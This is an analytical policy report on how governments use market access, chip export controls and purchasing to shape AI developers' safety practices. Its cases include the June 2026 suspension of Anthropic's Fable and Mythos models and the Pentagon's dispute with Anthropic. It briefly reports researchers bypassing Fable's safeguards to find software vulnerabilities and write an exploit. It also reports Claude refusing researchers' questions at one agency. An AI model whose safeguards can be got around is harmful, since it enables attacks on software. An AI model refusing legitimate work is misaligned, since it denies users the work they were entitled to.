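A foreign company with no office in South Korea may need to appoint a local representative if its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won ($662 million), its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or it had a million daily users in the country. Most of South Korea's requirements are cheap to meet for that country alone, since a developer can provide a notice in Korean or a representative in Seoul without changing its model.

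South Korea's penalties are light too. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life. A fine that small would not make a developer spend millions on testing. But the ministry in charge can order a company to suspend a service, and OpenAI said in 2025 that only the United States had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than South Korea. A credible threat of suspension would therefore give the government far more leverage than its fines do, although the government would have to be willing to cut off many of its own citizens.

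## Whether withholding chips and models changes what states do

Market-access conditions affect developers that want to sell, but suppliers can also put pressure on states and companies that want to buy. The United States has done this repeatedly since October 2022 by withholding chips, chipmaking machines, rented computing power and, for 18 days in June 2026, two finished models. Some of this pressure changed what foreign governments and companies did, but the United States rarely used it to ask for safer AI.

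### Who controls the supply

Developers of frontier models depend on a few suppliers, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

| What a developer needs | Leading suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Manufacturing of the most advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
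| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | Netherlands |
| Rented computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States, with data centres in many countries |
| Access to frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States |

American export law also covers many foreign products made with American technology. A December 2024 Commerce Department rule extended this reach and tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment (Covington, 2024). Washington still needs its allies' cooperation, since their companies could try to redesign their machines without American parts. When it tightened its equipment rules in October 2023, it was apparently trying to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

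A chip keeps working for years after delivery, so a chip supplier can threaten only to withhold future sales. A cloud company or model developer can cut off a customer's access within a day. But a customer can switch to another model much faster than it can replace a data centre.

### Selling, withholding and bargaining

American officials have disagreed about what export policy is for. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Winter-Levy (2024) distinguished strategies of control, diffusion and leverage.

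Supporters of control want to keep the best chips and models within a small group of close allies. Many of them expect AI to transform the balance of power within a few years. They worry that a foreign government could steal models from a data centre on its territory or seize the building. They also worry that each new competitor at the frontier would put more pressure on everyone to skip safety tests.

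Supporters of diffusion want to sell widely, because customers who build on American technology will find it expensive to leave. They tend to think AI will spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, so they see little value in briefly delaying a rival. They also warn that controls create competitors. American limits on satellite exports, for example, may have helped foreign satellite makers grow.

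Under a strategy of leverage, Washington sells American technology in return for concessions. It needs a good estimate of how much the buyer depends on that technology, because asking for too little gives away a strategic asset for minor concessions, and asking for too much may lose the buyer to China.

Only the third strategy gives the target state a reason to change its conduct. Under the other two, the state either cannot regain access by complying or can buy freely whether or not it complies. A control policy meant to slow China's AI development can succeed without winning any promise from Beijing, so the absence of a promise does not show that it failed.

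### The 2022 controls and the rental route

The US export controls of October 2022 denied China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips critical for military advantage. The United States did not offer to lift the controls in return for anything, so a Chinese developer could not have regained access by testing its models more carefully.

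Nvidia responded by selling China slower chips that fell just within the limits. In October 2023 Washington banned most of those too, and Nvidia designed a still weaker chip, the H20. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips in other countries that they could not legally buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and other Chinese companies.

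Renting weakened the controls because it improved China's outside option. Suppose that buying the best American chips is worth 100 to a Chinese developer, renting them in Malaysia is worth 85, and using Chinese chips is worth 50. If Washington bans only sales, the developer loses 15. If it also stops the renting, the loss rises to 50.

The rule that the US government released on 16 November 2026 is an attempt to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia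 and Iran. Regulators add up the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting its rental between them.

Washington has also tried to use the rule to keep some leverage over chips that are already abroad. A foreign data centre needs American permission if it later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explained.

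Unlike the 2022 controls, the new rule calls for action by third countries and their companies. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to share this information, its supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the recipient is an American company that reports monthly. Washington has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

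It is too early to judge the response. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which may be an early sign of compliance. But according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

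The rule may also face a legal challenge, because BIS previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export and supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also reports signs of a split within the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A data centre operator that expects a court or a later official to reverse the rule has less reason to turn away a large Chinese customer.

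### Slower chips for rare earths

Sales of the H20 became part of a wider trade dispute in April 2025. The United States began requiring a licence for the chip, which stopped sales. The same month, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. Carmakers and arms manufacturers depend on these magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it had run short of them.

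In May, Washington also withheld software that Chinese companies use to design chips. In July, after the two governments agreed on terms for rare-earth exports, it released the software and said it would allow H20 sales again. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets. Washington had therefore used access to chips to win a concession from Beijing on rare earths rather than AI safety. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15 percent of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

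A second round followed in the autumn, when the United States extended its export bans to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which would have covered some goods made abroad with only traces of Chinese material. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, and each government suspended its new measure for a year.

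China's ability to retaliate makes any demand risky for the United States. Suppose a threat to withhold chips carries a 30 percent chance that China cuts off rare earths, which would do the United States 25 units of harm. The expected harm is 7.5 units. Washington would not make the threat for a Chinese safety promise it values at 5 units, but it might for a trade concession worth 10. A government that cares only moderately about AI safety will therefore use its chip leverage for something else.

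Using rare-earth leverage also weakens it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that it could expand magnet production. But new mines and refineries, like China's chip factories, take years to build.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The licensing rules that followed limited the quantity, prohibited military use, and required outside testing of the chips' performance. Buyers had to have adequate security procedures but did not have to test the models they trained on the chips.

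### Whether China still needs American chips

In November 2026 Bessent linked the small number of Chinese orders for the H200 to China's effort to build its own chips, The Straits Times reported. China has made progress towards substitutes. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made in a Chinese factory, using a more advanced process than American controls aimed to allow. Huawei also sells AI chips to Chinese developers. But producing good chips by the million is much harder than producing one. In December 2024 Winter-Levy said Chinese factories were producing too few working chips even for China. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

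Chinese developers' statements and behaviour suggest that the chip controls still constrain them. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in Malaysia, which they would have had less reason to do if Chinese chips were as good.

The missing H200 orders could have other explanations. The Chinese government may be discouraging companies from buying American chips, even if they want them, to guarantee customers for Huawei. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and urged companies to avoid it. Alternatively, companies may prefer to rent newer chips abroad, since the H200 is Nvidia's second-best type.

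The November rule could help distinguish between these explanations. If renting becomes harder and H200 orders rise, companies were probably renting what they could not buy. If orders stay low, a high price for smuggled chips would mean that companies still want American chips and that Beijing is keeping them from buying. In that case, cutting off sales would hurt the companies but put little pressure on the government, which has already chosen to do without the chips.

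### Chips for security promises

The Biden administration's diffusion framework of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to attach conditions to chip sales. Eighteen allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. The rest, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced national limits of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027.

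A company in the middle group of countries could get more chips by earning a certificate from the Commerce Department. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a certified company would have been allowed more than six times the limit for its whole country. In return, it would have had to strengthen its compliance procedures and reconsider its business with embargoed countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reported that American cloud companies could get a worldwide authorisation if they kept at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

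The framework was close to the chip club that Belfield had proposed, except that its conditions concerned the theft and diversion of technology rather than the safety of the models that customers train. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the framework, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Nobody can therefore know whether Indian or Polish companies would have met the conditions or turned to China.

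The Gulf states offer better evidence, because they did accept conditions. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company. Washington withheld the licences for the chips involved while it negotiated security terms. Winter-Levy reported that G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment, and that Microsoft still complained about how long the licences took. Emirati sources told him that China cited the delay as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner.

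G42 made large concessions, probably because it had no other source of advanced chips. China could not make enough for itself and was unlikely to export many. Saudi Arabia faced similar limits but kept more of its options open by increasing its joint ventures with Chinese companies and investing $400 million in the AI developer Zhipu.

The Trump administration offered the Gulf states far more chips. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres and to align its security rules with Washington's. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest processors, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

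In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht writes that the planned OpenAI data centre in the UAE will have enough chips for almost any purpose, and he expects G42 to train its own models eventually. He points out that many buyers want a supply of AI that foreigners cannot restrict. A seller that gives them this independence loses some of its leverage. Washington therefore has the most leverage before it delivers the chips, although a buyer that wants to keep up will soon need newer ones.

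G42 signed the Seoul commitments a month after Microsoft announced its investment in the company. The US government could have made the chip export licences depend on G42 carrying out the safety framework it published under those commitments, but neither the US nor the UAE government has said that it did.

### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations that defend computer networks. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

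Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it turned off both Fable and Mythos for everyone. The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still arranging access to Mythos for more partners, including foreign ones.

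Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies exporting chip technology to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used one to restrict access to an AI model. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited two legal provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
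- Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that goods or technology will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither provision fits easily. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also explains why it is doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce might reply that a rival can use thousands of answers to train a copy. But the regulations let companies show foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls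 to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to measures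 that included looking for security risks and addressing them.

Here, withholding access did lead to safety promises in less than three weeks. But they came from Anthropic, an American company whose government could have imposed similar duties by law. Some of the promises also described existing practice, since Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The new filter may have prevented little harm. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests are right, attackers already had substitutes.

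The allies had done nothing wrong when they lost access, and they could not regain it by changing their conduct. The order applied to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan despite their intelligence ties with Washington, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Hendrix (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

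The US suspension of Anthropic models gave other governments a reason to look for alternatives. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether Britain's dependence on American companies had become a security risk. Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that Britain needed its own AI capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The suspension also strengthened the argument for a law to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign AI, which the European Commission had already proposed earlier in June.

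Building alternatives will be slow, because frontier models need large data centres and their developers can control who uses them. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) contrasted this with the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once the software was freely available worldwide. But openly available models are improving, and each improvement reduces what an ally would lose in another suspension.

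### How often safety was among the demands

Of the six cases, only the suspension of Mythos and Fable produced a known demand about how a developer should make its models safer.

| Case | What Washington wanted in return | What the targets did | Was safer AI a known demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on China from October 2022 | Nothing | Rented chips abroad and developed their own | No |
| Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Protection against theft and diversion | Had no time to respond | No |
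| Gulf chip deals, from 2024 | Fewer ties with China, security measures and investment | G42 cut its Chinese ties, and the UAE promised investment | No |
| H20 and H200 sales to China | Rare earths, a share of revenue and security conditions | Eased rare-earth exports but bought few H200s | No |
| Suspension of Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Better safeguards and cooperation from Anthropic | Anthropic agreed, while allies discussed building alternatives | Yes, from an American company |
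| Rule on overseas data centres, November 2026 | Checks on customers and limits on Chinese access | Too early to tell | No |

Security and safety sometimes overlap. Protecting a model from theft also keeps it away from people who would misuse it, and a data centre operator that knows its customers could help trace a dangerous training run. But G42 could meet every published condition on its chips and still release a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons.

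Negotiators of the Gulf deals had proposals for safety conditions to draw on. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI had argued for using export licences to spread safety and security rules. Winter-Levy listed commitments buyers might have to make, including reporting AI incidents, setting up safety institutes, and making their companies follow the G7's code of conduct. The deals' published terms emphasise security and include none of these three.

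The Trump administration has at times pressed other governments to regulate AI less. In July 2025 it adopted a policy of promoting exports of American AI, and in August its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged Asian and Pacific governments to accept the American offer and reject European "fear and overregulation" (IMD's *From consumers to code* (2025)). Trump also threatened that month to restrict chip exports over foreign digital rules, so a state that depends on American chips might weaken its AI rules to keep its supply.

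## Whether governments as buyers strengthen or weaken safety limits

Governments buy AI as well as regulating and restricting it, and their contracts can require things that no law does. Such a requirement, called a purchase condition, could make a developer test its models more carefully. But in 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used one to try to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

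### How a purchase condition works

An agency states its requirement when it invites bids, and each seller compares the profit from the contract with the cost of meeting the requirement. If the contract would bring a profit of 30 and the requirement costs 10, the seller accepts. If the requirement costs 40, the seller declines unless the contract brings another benefit worth at least 10. For example, other customers might trust a product more because the government uses it.

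A government contract gives the buying agency remedies that have no equivalent in the voluntary AI pledges. The agency can inspect the work, withhold payment or cancel. American law also lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. In May 2025 Raytheon and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had neglected security rules in defence contracts.

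A government's purchasing condition also reaches subcontractors when the main contractor must write it into their contracts. Since the end of 2017, companies that handle sensitive Pentagon data have had to follow a standard set of security controls and require the same of subcontractors that receive the data. At first the Pentagon let companies attest to their own compliance. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not applying the controls consistently, and in November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a certification scheme that uses outside assessors for more sensitive work. Even a contract with penalties therefore needs someone to check that the seller complies.

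The buyer has leverage when it provides a large share of the seller's income, when it can easily switch to another product, or when its approval attracts other customers. The seller has leverage when nobody else offers anything as good, or when the buyer has built the product into its systems and would need months to replace it.

### The Pentagon's demand

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an account of the dispute, most of which neither side contests. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the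 military asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of stopping it.

The Pentagon raised no security concern about these terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that month, and OpenAI had received one in June.

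In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

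Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for federal agencies, removed Anthropic from its main catalogue, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and said the two sides were "very close".

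### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon argued that elected authorities, not suppliers, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. Voters choose the president, Congress sets legal limits on the armed forces, and courts can enforce those limits, but the heads of software companies are not elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. If one supplier may forbid the use of its software in autonomous weapons, another might forbid its use in a war it considers unjust. The military could then face a different set of limits, with different definitions, from each supplier.

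The Pentagon also worried about what would happen in combat. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. Joel Thayer, who supported the government in court, made a related argument for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the military could not plan properly if a supplier it depended on reserved control over lawful uses.

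The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic had ruled out. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already provided the protection, so a private contract did not need to add to it.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly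 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's argument is a good reason for the government to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. It does not show that Anthropic had to sell Claude for every lawful purpose, because a government that can use another supplier keeps its power to decide. Amodei's offer to help with a transition largely rebuts the charge that he wanted a veto. But the military could not replace Claude immediately, and a disagreement over the limits might have affected operations until it did.

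Parnell's statement also weakens both sides' positions. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, it would have given up little by accepting the limits, apart from setting a precedent. Anthropic gained little by insisting on the limits if the law already prohibited both uses, unless it expected the law to change or officials to interpret it loosely.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

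| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Motive, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | To respond to its refusal of a contract term |

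On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first designation and the wider bans while the case continued. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage the military's AI purchases during a war and considered the financial risk to one company "relatively contained".

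Lin's August ruling found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already on military systems. Its remaining claim, that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, rested largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin thought the government's own conduct contradicted this claim, because it had kept negotiating with the company after the designation and was discussing uses for Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

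The appeals court had to decide only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable under a law with a broader definition of risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's alleged statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a similar refusal during active operations, when lives might depend on the model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malicious intent.

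Lin had given both incidents much less weight. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. These details make the incidents weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. But the question before the appeals court was closer to how much risk a defence secretary may refuse to accept, which these details do not settle.

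Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

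For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider bans. A defence contractor must remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Lin described. If Michael is right, the companies still disagree with the Pentagon about more than autonomous weapons and surveillance.

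Congress may settle the matter by changing the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence spending bill would prohibit the government from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

### What each side could threaten

The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company told the court that the full set of bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. Most of the Pentagon's leverage therefore came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns after the announcement, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

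Anthropic had an interest in describing the harm as severe, and Lin's March order prevented much of it. Despite its continuing exclusion, the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have given in.

Anthropic had some leverage too, because the military could not replace Claude quickly. CNBC reported that the Pentagon kept using it in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had relied on a single AI supplier and said it would "never again" do so, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, Tech Times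 reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Mythos was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which gave Anthropic another advantage. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, weeks after Trump ordered all agencies to drop Anthropic's products. The government wanted Mythos enough to work with the company, but the Pentagon still did not accept the two limits.

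### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. That month, Axios reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for work on classified systems. In April, the press reported that Google had agreed to similar wording.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. The extracts it published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

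OpenAI therefore obtained wording on both subjects Anthropic cared about, but its limit on weapons was weaker. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons, so a weapon could satisfy the policy even if Anthropic would not have allowed Claude to be used in it. OpenAI said its contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes could not weaken the protection. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the work his company lost, but the published wording supports his view that the two companies had not secured the same limits.

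A developer can impose a limit by itself only while its lead over rivals is worth more to the buyer than the forbidden uses. Suppose a military values Claude at 10 without limits and at 9 with them, and values a rival's unrestricted model at 7. It will keep Claude and accept the limits. If the rival's model improves to 9.5, the military will switch, and Anthropic's limits will no longer restrict the military. But if the rival insists on the same limits, its improved model will be worth only 8.5, and the military will stay with Claude.

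The Pentagon seems to have strongly wanted the limits removed, since it was willing to lose a model that Hegseth praised for its "exquisite capabilities". It may have cared more about the precedent than about any planned use. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so in a personal capacity, so the brief did not reduce the Pentagon's choice of suppliers.

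Anthropic held its two limits at some expense, although in the same month it dropped its general promise to pause. Giving up some defence work costs a developer much less than stopping work on its best model. The limits may also have influenced what OpenAI asked for, but they did not give the public the protection Anthropic wanted, because the military could obtain other models on looser terms. A law could apply the same limit to every supplier, and so could a purchase condition if the Pentagon chose to adopt one. Trump's understanding with Xi on human involvement in military decisions would be easier to check if American contracts specified which decisions a person must make.

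### Buying AI to raise safety standards

Government purchasing can also improve standards outside government. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel compared Californian cities that had adopted a green standard for their own buildings with similar cities that had not. They reported in 2014 that private developers adopted the standard faster in cities that had done so, and that more local professionals there had trained in it. Government demand had apparently given suppliers a reason to learn skills they could then sell to private customers too. An AI developer that builds a better safety test for a government contract could likewise use it on the models it sells to other customers.

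The US government has changed its conditions for buying AI several times. In 2024 the Biden administration told agencies to obtain more information about risks and testing when they bought AI. The Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025. The new guidance still required testing, monitoring and human oversight for uses with serious effects on people's rights or safety, but it exempted national security systems. In December 2025 the administration told agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to collect documents such as the seller's usage policy and a description of the model. A developer that spends heavily to meet one administration's conditions may therefore face different conditions under the next.

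Other governments have concentrated on the systems that affect their own citizens:

- California issued guidelines in 2024 under which state agencies assess the risks of generative AI before buying it, and sellers disclose whether their products contain it.
- Canada requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems, including those they buy, and demands stronger safeguards as the impact rises.
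- The EU has published model contract clauses on matters such as risk management and transparency, which public buyers may use voluntarily.
- The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local agencies started by the city of San José, offers members a standard form on which sellers describe how they trained and tested a system.

The GovAI Coalition's questionnaire comes closest to joint purchasing. A developer can ignore it more easily when it comes from one small city than when it comes from hundreds of agencies. But the coalition's members still buy separately, so a seller that refuses to answer loses only the contracts of buyers who insist on an answer. Full joint purchasing would put all the contracts at risk together, but the agencies would have to agree on what they need.

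These conditions are more likely to change what a developer discloses than how it trains a model, because filling in a form takes little work and retraining a model for one public buyer rarely makes sense. Researchers could test whether the conditions change more than disclosure by repeating Simcoe and Toffel's comparison, using developers that sell to governments and similar ones that do not.

None of the purchasing rules described here makes a sale depend on the Seoul commitments. Such a condition would be simple to write, since Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed at Seoul and all won Pentagon agreements in 2025. To make the commitments enforceable, an agency could require a seller to keep its safety framework in force and hand over its test results before each delivery. It could also reserve the right to cancel if the developer released a model that exceeded its own risk threshold.

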